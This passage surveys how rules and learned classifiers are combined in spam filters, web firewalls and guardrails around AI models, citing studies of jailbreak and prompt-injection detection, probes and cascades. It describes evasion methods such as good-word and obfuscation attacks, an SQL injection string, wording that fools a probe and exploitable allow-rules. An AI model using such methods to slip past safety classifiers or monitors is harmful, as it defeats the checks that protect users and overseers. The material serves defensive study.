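Kezins and colleagues also fitted probability distributions to the toxic prompts' vectors and calculated how much of each distribution scored above the threshold. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. This is a poor way to rank classifiers, because one that flagged everything would get 100%. GPT-2 came first even though it was the worst of the three at telling toxic text from harmless text (its AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.99 for Llama).

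### Paraphrase, other languages and context

Despite these failures, classifiers can catch requests that a written list would miss. Google DeepMind had a language model rewrite requests for help with cyberattacks as stories, and checked that the answers were still harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 79% of the stories and the selected probe caught 58%.

A classifier can also work in a language for which nobody has written rules. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Gradient Cuff caught 85% of the Bengali requests and GuardReasoner caught 65%. An English word list would have caught almost none. Prompt Guard caught none of these requests, so an operator has to test each language separately.

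Context helps a classifier distinguish between uses of the same word. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a classifier that wrongly flagged only 4.8% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The selected Gemini probe caught 91% of short requests for help with cyberattacks and flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, such as how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Both kinds of request mention exploits and vulnerabilities, so a filter based on those words would not reliably separate them.

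A classifier can wrongly flag fewer harmless prompts if it also reads the model's answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests on harmless prompts that look harmful, WildGuard flagged more than 10% when it read only the prompt and fewer than 5% when it also read the answer. For example, a question about poisons may be ambiguous until the classifier reads an answer that explains how to keep them away from children.

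## Rules as inputs to a learned score in spam filters and web firewalls

A hand-written rule can contribute to a score instead of blocking anything by itself, which lets a filter use clues that are too weak to justify blocking on their own. Spam filters have combined rules and learned models this way since the early 2000s, so there is a long record of how attackers respond.

### Adding up points in SpamAssassin

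SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, runs a set of tests on each email and adds up the scores of the tests that match (Apache SpamAssassin, *Adjusting Rule Scores*). If the total reaches a threshold, 5.0 by default, it marks the email as spam.

Many of the tests are regular expressions. Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf* gives examples, including a test for sender addresses that mix digits and letters and another for emails that claim to comply with Senate bill 1618, a US bill that spammers often cited although it never became law. A match on the address test is weak evidence of spam, because many ordinary people have digits in their email addresses.

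People write the tests by hand, and the project's developers fit the default points to large collections of labelled mail. A test that often matches spam and rarely matches legitimate mail gets more points. Some tests have negative points. For example, according to Egressif's *Spam filtering*, a valid DKIM signature, which confirms the domain that signed the email, can lower the total.

SpamAssassin also includes a *Bayesian* word model, which learns from labelled mail how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages. Its result enters the sum like any other test. For example, the test BAYES_99 matches when the model puts the probability of spam at 99% or more. Here is a sum with invented scores:

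| Test that matches | Points |
|---|---|
| The email has a "click here to be removed" link | 2.0 |
| The sender's address mixes digits and letters | 1.2 |
| The word model is almost certain that the email is spam | 3.5 |
| **Total** | **6.7** |

The filter marks this email as spam, although no single test would have been enough. If the spammer switches to an ordinary-looking address, the total falls to 5.5 and the filter still marks the email. If the spammer removes the link instead, the total falls to 4.7 and the email reaches the inbox. An attacker therefore only has to defeat enough tests to bring the total below 5.0.

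A filter that blocked on any match would have stopped all three versions, but it would also have stopped every legitimate email with digits in the sender's address. The threshold controls this trade-off. SpamAssassin's documentation calls a threshold of 5.0 "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user, and advises internet providers to choose a more cautious one.

### How the word model scores an email

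The usual word model is called *naive Bayes*. It starts with the odds that any email is spam and multiplies them by a ratio for each word. For an email with the words "prize" and "meeting", the calculation is:

odds of spam = [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] × [P(prize | spam) / P(prize | legitimate)] × [P(meeting | spam) / P(meeting | legitimate)]

P(prize | spam) is the share of spam emails that contain "prize". Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds of spam are 1 to 1. "Prize" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 20. "Meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 0.1. An email with only "prize" has odds of 20 to 1, or a 95% probability of being spam. Adding "meeting" lowers the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%.

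Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. "Prize" contributes 3.0, "meeting" contributes −2.3, and the total is 0.7. Naive Bayes therefore adds up points much as SpamAssassin does, with one test for each word.

The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent within spam and within legitimate mail. But "prize" and "winner" tend to appear together, so the model counts much of the same evidence twice.

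A spammer can lower this total by hiding "prize" or by adding "meeting". Spammers have done both.

### Hiding the incriminating words

Early filters gave large scores to words such as "free", so spammers disguised them. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (Bhowmick and Hazarika, 2016) lists spellings such as "f-r-e-e" and "V-I-A-G-R-A", as well as words split by HTML comments. A mail program hides the comment in `fr<!--xx-->ee` and displays "free", but a filter that searches the raw HTML doesn't find the word.

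Normalisation can undo this trick by removing the comment before the check. A statistical filter can also learn the disguise. Legitimate emails almost never contain "vi@gra", so once the filter has seen a few examples, the misspelling is stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Bhowmick and Hazarika report that retraining made spammers switch to new disguises.

Spammers then put their text into images, which left the word model with little text to analyze. SpamAssassin gained plug-ins that extract text from images, and spammers distorted the letters to defeat them. Other filters kept signatures of known spam images, so spammers made small random changes to each copy.

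### Adding innocent words

Spammers could also leave in the words that suggest spam and add enough innocent ones to outweigh them. Paul Graham, a programmer who helped popularise Bayesian spam filters, doubted this would work. He argued that the most useful innocent words are the names of the recipient's friends and terms from the recipient's work, which a spammer cannot know.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer would need to add to get a message past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 emails labelled by Hotmail users. One used naive Bayes and the other *maximum entropy*, which is equivalent to the logistic model in the earlier toy filter. They set both thresholds to give 10% false alarms, partly because users disagree about what counts as spam.

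Random dictionary words made the emails look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. Common English words worked, but a spammer would usually have needed about a thousand or more. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam were much more efficient.

An attacker who could send test messages to the filter did even better. Lowd and Meek's method starts with a legitimate email and changes it word by word toward a spam email until the filter blocks it. The blocked message is only just over the threshold, so if adding a dictionary word gets it through, that word lowers the spam score. A longer version of the method also ranks these words by how much they lower the score. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, with the average number of test messages in brackets.

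| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From public text, without testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| By testing, keeping the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| By testing, keeping the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary use, but it was much easier to defeat when attackers could test messages against it. Training had given some words very large negative weights, so adding a few of those words to a spam message was enough to get it through.

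These results don't fully answer Graham, who was thinking of a filter trained on one person's mail. Lowd and Meek trained each filter on mail from many users, which makes it easier to find words that work for everyone.

Retraining was the only effective defence Lowd and Meek found. When the attacks added up to 100 words per email, naive Bayes blocked 63% to 87% less spam, and maximum entropy blocked more than 99% less. After retraining on examples of the altered spam, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. But the retraining examples and the test emails used words from the same lists. The experiment shows that a filter can learn to ignore words from a list used in its training, but a spammer could then look for a new list.

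Retraining can also cause false alarms. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes data in which a poisoning attack made a filter more likely to treat legitimate mail as spam. If users mark many messages containing "meeting" as spam, the filter will start to give a higher spam score to any message with that word. One proposed remedy was to ignore common words, since spammers can easily guess them.

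SpamAssassin's scoring also limits the damage by letting the word model add or subtract only a fixed number of points. In the earlier example, innocent words could remove the model's 3.5 points and get the email through. But if the hand-written tests had given the email 8 points, no choice of words could have gotten it through under SpamAssassin's default scores.

### Limiting what added words can do

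A developer can also change how the model learns its weights. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes the benefit of spreading weight evenly over many words. An attacker can cancel one point of evidence with a single innocent word if that word has a weight of −1, but needs at least ten innocent words if none has a weight below −0.1.

Lowd and Meek tried a version of this by training the maximum-entropy filter to prefer smaller weights. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes. Zhang and colleagues also warn that shrinking a filter's vocabulary can make evasion easier even if ordinary accuracy stays the same.

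*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) went further and banned negative weights. In the toy filter described earlier, an email with "prize" and "click" has a total of 0.5, and the filter blocks anything at or above zero. If training has also given "meeting" a weight of −1.0, adding that word lowers the total to −0.5 and gets the email through. Without negative weights, the weight of "meeting" can't fall below zero, so adding the word leaves the total at 0.5 or raises it.

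The researchers tested this on two public email collections from 2006 and 2007. They assumed the attacker knew every weight and could add words but not remove any. Adding seven words was enough to get every spam email past the ordinary 2006 filter, and four were enough for 2007. Adding words could not help spam get past the constrained filters.

| Filter | Accuracy without an attack | Recall | Precision |
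|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 96.5% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| 2006, no negative weights | 82.6% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| 2007, ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2007, no negative weights | 93.6% | 94.0% | 96.2% |

Assuming the test mail had the same share of spam as the full collections, the constrained filters wrongly flagged about 15% of legitimate emails in the 2006 test and 7% in the 2007 test. The likely reason is that mentioning a meeting can no longer lower the spam score of a legitimate email about a prize. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms but let more spam through.

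Fleshman and colleagues suggest running an ordinary model most of the time and switching to the constrained one when there are signs of an attack. This would limit the constrained model's drawbacks to those periods, but the operator would need a reliable way to detect attacks. The constraint also doesn't protect against misspelling, because a spammer who writes "pr1ze" avoids the points for "prize" instead of adding innocent words.

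Another defence is to score parts of an email separately, so that innocent words in one part can't offset spam in another. The Gemini probe described earlier similarly scores short windows of a long prompt. Fleshman and colleagues report that an earlier filter of this kind had 74.3% recall and 77.2% precision under attack on the 2006 collection, which is worse than the filter without negative weights.

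### Gmail's additional models

Gmail blocks certain risky types of file, including executable programs and JavaScript files (Somanchi, 2017). These rules don't feed into a score, so innocent words in the email can't offset them.

In 2019, Google added spam-filtering models built with TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, to Gmail. *Spam does not bring us joy* (Kumaran, 2019) reports that they worked alongside Gmail's existing rules and learned models and blocked about 100 million more spam messages a day. Google doesn't explain how Gmail combines the results.

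Kumaran says the new models caught three kinds of spam that had been very hard to detect: messages made up of images, messages with hidden embedded content, and messages from newly created domains that mixed a little spam with legitimate traffic. All three would be difficult for a filter that relies on visible words or a sender's past behaviour, since an image contains no text to count and a new domain has almost no history.

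The 100 million figure is hard to reconcile with Google's other numbers. VentureBeat's *Gmail is now blocking 100 million more spam emails a day* cites an earlier Google statement that it stopped 10 million spam and malicious emails a minute, or 14.4 billion a day. An extra 100 million would be a 0.7% increase. But Google also said that Gmail already blocked more than 99.9% of such messages, which would have left at most about 14 million a day to catch. The numbers must cover different periods or count different things.

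Google said in 2015 that less than 0.05% of legitimate mail ended up in spam folders. Kumaran's announcement shows that the new models found spam the older layers had missed, but it doesn't give a new false-alarm rate, so we can't tell how many legitimate emails they also stopped.

### Old attacks on newer models

Misspelling and added words still work against neural networks, although some recent tests make the attacks look more practical than they are.

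In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) trained or adapted six neural networks, which correctly classified 97% to 99% of emails from the energy company Enron. They then took the words that counted most towards a spam verdict in one network, an LSTM, and replaced them with a token that the filters didn't recognise. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 55.4%, barely better than guessing on a test set that was about half spam. Deleting the words lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 98.9% to 77.6%, and inserting random characters into them lowered it to 77.1%.

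A spammer would struggle to use these attacks. Deleting an email's most important words may remove its sales pitch, and one of the character-level attacks garbled words, turning "localhost" into "loscahblhost". Replacing words with synonyms kept the text readable but lowered the LSTM's accuracy only to 96.3%.

Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, tested how adding words to emails affects spam detection by two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT. After training on Enron emails, both models missed about 1% of the spam. Tang and Li then found 11 innocent words by attacking a simpler filter. When they put these words at the start of each email, both models missed all the spam. Depending on the model and its training, the models missed 27% to 38% of the spam with the words after the first sentence, and 1% to 5% with the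 words at the end.

The models received only the first 32 tokens of each email, and 11 unusual words could take up most of that space. An attack at the start therefore pushed the spam out of the input, while an attack at the end often fell outside it. This is a simpler explanation than Tang and Li's suggestion that early words shape how a language model interprets the rest. A filter that processed the whole email might have done much better.

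The 11 words also lend some support to Graham's argument. They included "enrononline" and "kaminski" (an Enron employee's name), which would be of little use against another company's filter. But a spammer who targets one company can find such names on its website.

Developers can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge an email without training it on labelled mail. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models this way on detecting phishing emails, which try to obtain passwords or money by fraud.

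| Model | Phishing caught, English | False alarms, English | False alarms, Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.9% | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.9% | 2.4% | 30.6% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 24.1% | 44.1% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of only nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones, so the catch rates are very rough. Attacks such as rewording the email or planting instructions in it succeeded 10% to 40% of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

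A larger model isn't always better at sorting mail. *Measure Before You Train* (2026) compared several systems on 231 emails from one person's multilingual inbox. A simple classifier based on word counts identified the type of message correctly 78.8% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best general-purpose language model tested. With so few emails, the difference in accuracy could be chance, but the simple classifier was clearly faster, taking less than a millisecond per email compared with 0.76 seconds for the language model. Only three of the emails were spam, so the test provides almost no evidence about spam detection.

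*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) proposes, as future research, combining language models with hand-written filters to separate spam from legitimate mail. It also reports wrong labels in public test collections and notes that some labels are subjective. A conference invitation may be spam to one person and useful to another, so a filter can't classify it correctly for both without information about the recipient.

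### Web firewalls with hand-set and learned weights

Web firewalls use the same design to protect websites. One common threat is *SQL injection*, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. If a website copies the username directly into a database query, the attacker can enter `admin'--` as the username. The quotation mark ends the username, and the two hyphens turn the rest of the query, including the password check, into a comment. The attacker can then log in without a password.

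ModSecurity is an open-source firewall that checks requests against the Core Rule Set, a collection of regular expressions written by security experts. Each rule has a severity of 2, 3, 4 or 5 points, and the firewall blocks a request if the matching rules' points total more than a threshold. An operator can choose among four "paranoia levels", each adding rules to the one below.

These weights are based on how much damage an attack could do, not on labelled data as SpamAssassin's default points are. A rule for a highly damaging attack gets five points even if it often matches harmless requests, so a rule's weight doesn't indicate how strongly a match suggests an attack.

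*ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024) kept the rules but learned their weights. It represented each request as a list of ones and zeros showing which rules matched, and trained several models on 40,000 labelled examples. The table shows the share of attacks caught in a separate test, with each threshold set to allow 1% false alarms.

| Rules for SQL injection in use | Hand-set weights | Learned weights (logistic regression) |
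|---|---|---|
| 20 (level 1, the default) | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 51 (level 2) | 75.5% | 99.3% |
| 60 (level 4) | 68.6% | 99.4% |

With hand-set weights, adding rules made the firewall miss more attacks, because the extra rules also matched harmless requests and the threshold had to rise to keep false alarms at 1%. The learned model could give such rules little weight, and it gave no weight to 18 of them.

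Scano and colleagues report an improvement of about 45%, but that figure compares the two methods at level 4, where the hand-set weights did worst. A fairer baseline is the hand-set weights at level 1, the default. Against that baseline, detection rises from 92.5% to 99.4%, which removes more than nine-tenths of the misses. Learning made no difference at level 1 itself, probably because the remaining attacks matched none of the 20 rules, so changing the weights couldn't catch them.

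Even so, a false-alarm rate of 1% would be too high for many busy websites.

*ModSec-AdvLearn*, a companion paper by Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023), tested the same idea against an adaptive attacker. A program disguised each attack without changing what it did, for example by adding comments or replacing `1=1` with `1 LIKE 1`. It could try up to 2,000 times and kept the changes that lowered the firewall's score. The researchers also trained some models on disguised attacks, a method called *adversarial training*.

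They used two collections, one with harmless queries that a program had generated and one with harmless requests based on real traffic. These are the shares of attacks caught with all the rules on and 1% false alarms, using a linear model for the learned weights:

| Weights | Generated queries: plain attacks | Generated queries: disguised attacks | Real traffic: plain attacks | Real traffic: disguised attacks |
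|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set | 61.0% | 39.1% | 75.7% | 30.9% |
| Learned | 86.8% | 64.0% | 99.4% | 69.9% |
| Learned with adversarial training | 85.3% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 93.5% |

The hand-set weights did better with fewer rules, but even at their best levels they caught only 45.9% and 59.5% of the disguised attacks. Adversarial training barely reduced performance on plain attacks, whereas the ban on negative weights in spam filters reduced performance more.

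Retraining worked by moving weight away from rules that the disguises could avoid. These made up more than a third of the rules, and the ordinary learned model had weighted them heavily. The retrained model gave more weight to rules that the program couldn't avoid and to rules that the disguises themselves triggered, much as "vi@gra" became evidence of spam. However, the same program produced the disguises for training and testing. Although it attacked each model afresh, an attacker with other kinds of disguise might do better.

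Floris and colleagues also tried limiting the size of the weights. If an attacker can switch at most *λ* rules on or off, the total of a linear model can change by at most *λ* times its largest weight. Training can therefore minimise:

loss + *λ* × max |*wᵢ*|

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of rule *i*. When trained without disguised examples, this model caught 98.3% of the disguised attacks in the real-traffic collection but only 58.7% in the generated one. The formula assumes that an attacker can switch each rule separately, but in practice, one change to a query often affects several rules.

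Even after adversarial training, the linear model had negative weights on some rules. If harmless extra text can trigger one of those rules, an attacker can add it to lower the score, just as a spammer adds "meeting" to an email.

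## Ways to connect rules and classifiers around an AI model

Spam filters and web firewalls can turn each rule into points in a single score. Around an AI model, developers more often keep rules and classifiers as separate filters and connect their decisions in one of these ways:

| Arrangement | What goes in | What decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either filter can block | Both filters receive every input | Any filter that flags the input | False alarms add up |
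| Cascade | A cheap filter receives everything and a costly one receives a selection | The cheap filter for most inputs, the costly one for the rest | The costly filter never receives what the cheap one clears |
| Override | Both filters receive every input | The rule if it matches, otherwise the classifier | A bad allow-rule switches off the classifier |
| Rule over learned features | The rule receives a model's internal features | The rule | The features don't mean what the rule's author thinks |
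| Confirmed finds go on a list | The list receives items that a classifier flagged and a person confirmed | The list for copies, the classifier for new items | A wrong entry blocks every copy |

### Letting either filter block

If either the rules or the classifier can block an input, a harmful input has to get past both. But the system also raises every false alarm that either would raise alone, so a poor rule can cause it to block many harmless inputs even when the classifier is good.

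A September 2026 guide from the software company Red Hat gives a small example using NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. Its author wrote 35 regular expressions to detect prompt injection and jailbreaks, then tried them and ProtectAI's learned detector on the same 13 prompts. The first two rows below give the results, and the last two are derived from them.

| Filter | Attacks caught, out of 7 | Harmless prompts blocked, out of 6 |
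|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 3 | 4 |
| Classifier alone | 6 | 0 |
| Either can block | 6 | 4 |
| Both must agree | 3 | 0 |

The classifier caught all three attacks that the patterns caught, so adding the patterns would only have blocked harmless prompts, such as a question about how to turn off a webcam filter. The example is weak evidence of how good either filter is in general, because the author chose some of these prompts to show how patterns fail, and the same classifier did much worse on Li and Liu's harmless sentences.

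A pattern that matches access keys would complement this classifier better, because a prompt-injection detector wasn't trained to find them.

### Sending part of the traffic to a slower filter

In a *cascade*, a cheap filter checks everything and sends only some inputs to a costly one. Suppose the first check takes 1 ms and sends 5% of the traffic to a model that takes 200 ms:

average delay = 1 + 0.05 × 200 = 11 ms

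Sending every request to the model would take 200 ms per request. Sending only some of them reduces the average wait to 11 ms, but 95% of users wait 1 ms and the other 5% wait 201 ms.

The danger is that harmful messages cleared by the first filter never reach the second. If the first filter forwards 80% of harmful messages to the second, which catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 76% overall. Even a perfect second filter couldn't raise that above 80%. An attacker has to evade only one of the two filters, not both as in the previous arrangement. In return, the cascade blocks a harmless message only if both filters flag it.

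Operators usually set a low threshold for the first filter and accept many false alarms. They can also send a random sample of the messages it clears to the second filter, but this finds misses slowly when harmful messages are rare. If 100 messages per million are harmful and the first filter clears 20 of them, a 1% sample would include about one miss for every five million messages screened.

Either stage of a two-stage filter can use rules or a classifier. Meta's *CodeShield* describes a cascade that uses rules at both stages to check code written by AI models. The first stage takes less than 100 ms and settles about 90% of inputs. It sends suspicious code to a more thorough analysis that takes about 300 ms.

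Some cascades pass an input to the next filter only when the first can't classify it confidently. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a method that sends a language model only the inputs whose probe scores fall within a set margin of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.1, for example, the language model would classify inputs that score between 0.4 and 0.6. The probe alone would allow an input that scores 0.1 and block one that scores 0.9.

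Sending only the first filter's borderline cases to a language model works well when most of the filter's mistakes are close calls. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested this kind of cascade, with a probe as the first filter, on conversations where a bad answer could cause serious harm. The cascade did better than the probe or the language model alone at a range of computing budgets, even when the language model was worse than the probe. But the paper also reports that ethical-sounding language could fool the probe, as in a prompt that advocated "responsible money laundering". If that wording produces a very low score, the prompt doesn't count as borderline and the language model never receives it.

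Widening the band doesn't always improve accuracy. In the Gemini tests, error started to rise again once the probe sent too many cases to the language model, although the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. Presumably the language model had begun to overrule the probe's correct decisions.

The threshold's position also affects how many inputs reach the slower stages. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a cascade that starts with classifiers small enough to run on an ordinary processor. On four test sets, widening the margin around the threshold from 0.05 to 0.15 changed F1 by no more than a few thousandths. On toxic text, the same change sent most inputs to the slowest stage and raised the delay from 59 to 75 ms. The threshold for toxic text was 0.15, so the wider band probably covered every score from 0 to 0.30, where most harmless text would fall.

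### Do cheap probes remove the speed argument for rules?

Speed has been one of the main reasons to put a rule at the front of a cascade. In Red Hat's example, the pattern check took about 6 ms, compared with 90 ms for the classifier. Probes weaken this argument because they reuse numbers the main model has already computed.

Anthropic's safeguards now need much less computation to screen traffic. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, reports that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of test jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In the newer version, a probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and sends flagged exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. Anthropic estimates that this version adds about 1%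 to the computation, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic.

A company that runs its own model therefore gains little speed by putting a word list in front of a probe. Rules such as rate limits and hash matches can still save compute by rejecting a request before the model starts processing it. Companies that rent a model through an API usually can't read its activations, so a rule or a small encoder remains their cheapest first check.

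The speed of a check matters even less when the product itself is slow. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) explains that generating a video takes long enough for a language model to check the request in the meantime. The check doesn't make the user wait longer, but OpenAI still pays for the computation.

Rules can also establish facts that a probe can't. A probe might detect that an image looks abusive, but not whether the file is on NCMEC's list. Exactness is therefore a stronger reason than speed to use rules around the newest models.

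### Overriding the classifier in one direction

A developer may want rules to be able to override a model's decision. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* gives a recipe in which a language model labels each message "safe", "review" or "block". Rules then check for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses. A match can change the label to "block", but rules cannot change a "block" label.

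In Temporal's example, a user praises a product and adds an email address for "a special deal". The model labels the message safe because it is promotional but harmless, but the rule blocks it because it contains an email address. The software stores the model's reasoning with the final decision, so a reviewer can see that the model and the rule gave different results. An attacker might get the model to answer "safe", but the rule would still apply.

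This recipe blocks a message whenever either filter would block it. It calls the language model for every message, including those that a rule would block. Running the rules first would avoid those calls but lose the record of disagreements between the two filters.

An *allow-rule* lets a message through even if the classifier flags it, which makes it riskier than a block-rule. Suppose a classifier catches 90 out of 100 harmful messages. With a block-rule added, the system still catches those 90 even if the rule is useless. But suppose the operator instead allows any message that contains "for my chemistry homework" because the classifier keeps flagging students. Attackers who learn the phrase can add it to all 100 messages, and the system will catch none.

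Mistakes in allow-rules are also harder to notice, because an attacker whose message gets through has no reason to report it. Block-rules can do damage too, as ChatGPT's list of names did, but that list caused missing answers rather than harmful ones.

Like account rules, allow-rules are safer when they depend on facts an attacker can't change. OpenAI scans material in Sora, including material from business customers, for child sexual abuse content unless a customer meets "rigorous criteria" for removing the scan. That exemption depends on who the customer is, so no wording in a prompt can trigger it.

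### Writing rules over learned features

Rules can check a model's internal features instead of the text itself. Aswal and Hudelot (2025) wrote rules over features they found inside a small Llama 3.2 model, in a system called *LLMSymGuard* or ConceptGuard.

The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a neural network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on 1,500 harmful prompts and obtained 8,192 features, most of which were almost never active. Of the 473 that were active more often, 339 responded to things like punctuation or stock phrases. One of these responded to the word "here", which appeared in an opening sentence that the researchers had added to every prompt. The other 134 responded to meaningful content, such as words about crime and escaping the police.

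A feature "fires" when its activation is well above its average. Each rule sets how many features must fire before the system blocks a prompt. Aswal and Hudelot tested the rules on 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, and compared them with a small version of Llama Guard 3.

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.2% | 0% |
| Rule: all 134 features fire | 0% | 0% |
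| Rule: any feature fires | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Rule: at least 8 features fire on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |

The last rule caught twice as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard, but this doesn't show that it is the better filter. Llama Guard raised no false alarms, so a lower threshold might have caught many more attacks with an acceptable number of false alarms. Aswal and Hudelot also searched through many settings and reported the best ones, which tends to overstate performance.

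A false-alarm rate of 21.6% is far too high for blocking users. In the earlier example of a million messages with 100 harmful ones, the rule would block about 216,000 harmless messages to catch 79 harmful ones. As the first stage of a cascade, it would send more than a fifth of the traffic to the second filter and still miss 21 of the harmful messages.

The rules are also less transparent than they look. "At least 8 features on the same token" is easy to understand, but 131 of the 134 features responded strongly to prompts in one broad category, "Illegal and Dangerous Activities", so knowing which features fired may not explain much about why the system blocked a prompt. Aswal and Hudelot left rules for specific kinds of harm to future work. They also used only the first layer of the model, where features tend to be simple, so features from later layers might suit such rules better.

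### Adding confirmed finds to a list

A classifier can also supply new entries for a rule-based filter. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company checks uploads against hashes from Thorn, a non-profit that makes child-safety tools, and against material flagged by its own child safety team. Thorn's classifier looks for abuse images that nobody has listed yet. Once a reviewer confirms such an image, the team can add its hash to the list, which will then catch later copies without running the classifier again.

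The human review is essential. In the earlier example of rare harmful content, a good filter raised about 1,090 flags, of which only 90 were correct. Adding every flagged item to a list automatically would produce about 1,000 wrong entries, and each would block all copies of a harmless file. If companies share the list, the wrong entries would spread to every company that uses it.

The classifier's misses also leave gaps in the list. OpenAI's reviewers examine content only when a classifier flags possible abuse, so if the classifier misses a certain kind of image, nobody reviews it and its hash is never added to the list that way. Lists from other organisations and reports from users can fill part of the gap.

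OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends the same combination to outside developers, along with keyword and web-address blocks that can stop people from searching for the material. OpenAI warns that its general moderation model can't replace these tools. The model's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, so a developer who relied on it alone would have no check designed for abuse images.

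### From word lists to reasoning models at OpenAI

Most real systems combine several of these arrangements. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an image generator that used both word lists and classifiers:

| Part | What it was meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Refusals by ChatGPT | Requests on sensitive topics, including pictures in the style of a living artist |
| Prompt classifiers | Messages that might violate the usage policy |
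| Text blocklists | Listed terms in several categories, including names of public figures and living artists |
| Prompt rewriting | Names of public figures and branded objects, which ChatGPT replaced with general descriptions |
| Image classifiers | Sexual content and public figures in the finished picture |

For example, ChatGPT rewrote a request for "Lebron James as a jockey" as one for a professional basketball player as a jockey.

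The image classifiers were necessary because a prompt's wording doesn't reliably predict what the picture will contain. Testers could ask for "red liquid" and get a picture of blood. An early version also sometimes drew real celebrities when a user asked only for "a famous pop-star", a request that no list of names could have caught.

OpenAI tested the finished system on 500 real prompts that were likely to produce pictures of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% led to a picture of a public figure, and the rest produced other pictures. OpenAI doesn't break the results down further, so the blocklist's contribution is unknown.

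Sora kept the text blocklists in 2024. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that the company adjusted its blocklists and classifier thresholds after outside testers looked for weaknesses. Sora 2 also gained a reasoning model that checks finished videos in case a request got past the prompt filters.

The newer image generators rely more on language models. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI described the first check on a request as a set of safety classifiers. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, language models do this job by checking the request against policy. The card doesn't mention a word list, but OpenAI still includes blocklists in its general description of its detection systems, so it may still use them.

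In a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 1.64% of the prompts got an unsafe image past the safeguards of Images 2.0, compared with 1.09% and 1.41% for the two versions of Images 2.5. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both the generator and the safeguards had changed, so the test can't show whether the new first check works better than the old one.

### Meta's firewall for agents

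Meta uses LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of filters for AI agents, in its own products, according to *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025). Each part has a different job, according to Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture*. The results for the two learned detectors come from *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a research summary, and those for CodeShield come from *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026).

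| Part | How it works | What it should catch | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | Small learned classifier | Jailbreaks and injected instructions in messages and web pages | Caught 97.5%, with 1% false alarms |
| AlignmentCheck | Language model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions | An agent that no longer pursues the user's goal | Caught 83%, with 2.5% false alarms |
| Custom scanners | Regular expressions or short prompts for a language model | Known attack phrases, secrets and unwanted words | None, since developers write their own |
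| CodeShield | Written rules | Insecure code in eight programming languages | 96% precision, 79% recall |

PromptGuard, AlignmentCheck and CodeShield mostly check for different things. PromptGuard checks text before the agent acts on it. AlignmentCheck can catch an injection that PromptGuard misses, once the agent's behaviour changes. CodeShield would help only if the injection led the agent to write insecure code.

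LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo prompt-injection tests from 17.6% to 1.7%. The two learned detectors probably account for most of this reduction, because they are designed to catch prompt injection and CodeShield is not. Meta measured each detector's separate detection rate on private data, so those rates may not hold for other text. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged nearly all of Li and Liu's harmless sentences that contained trigger words, so the second version's 1% false-alarm rate needs checking on similar sentences.

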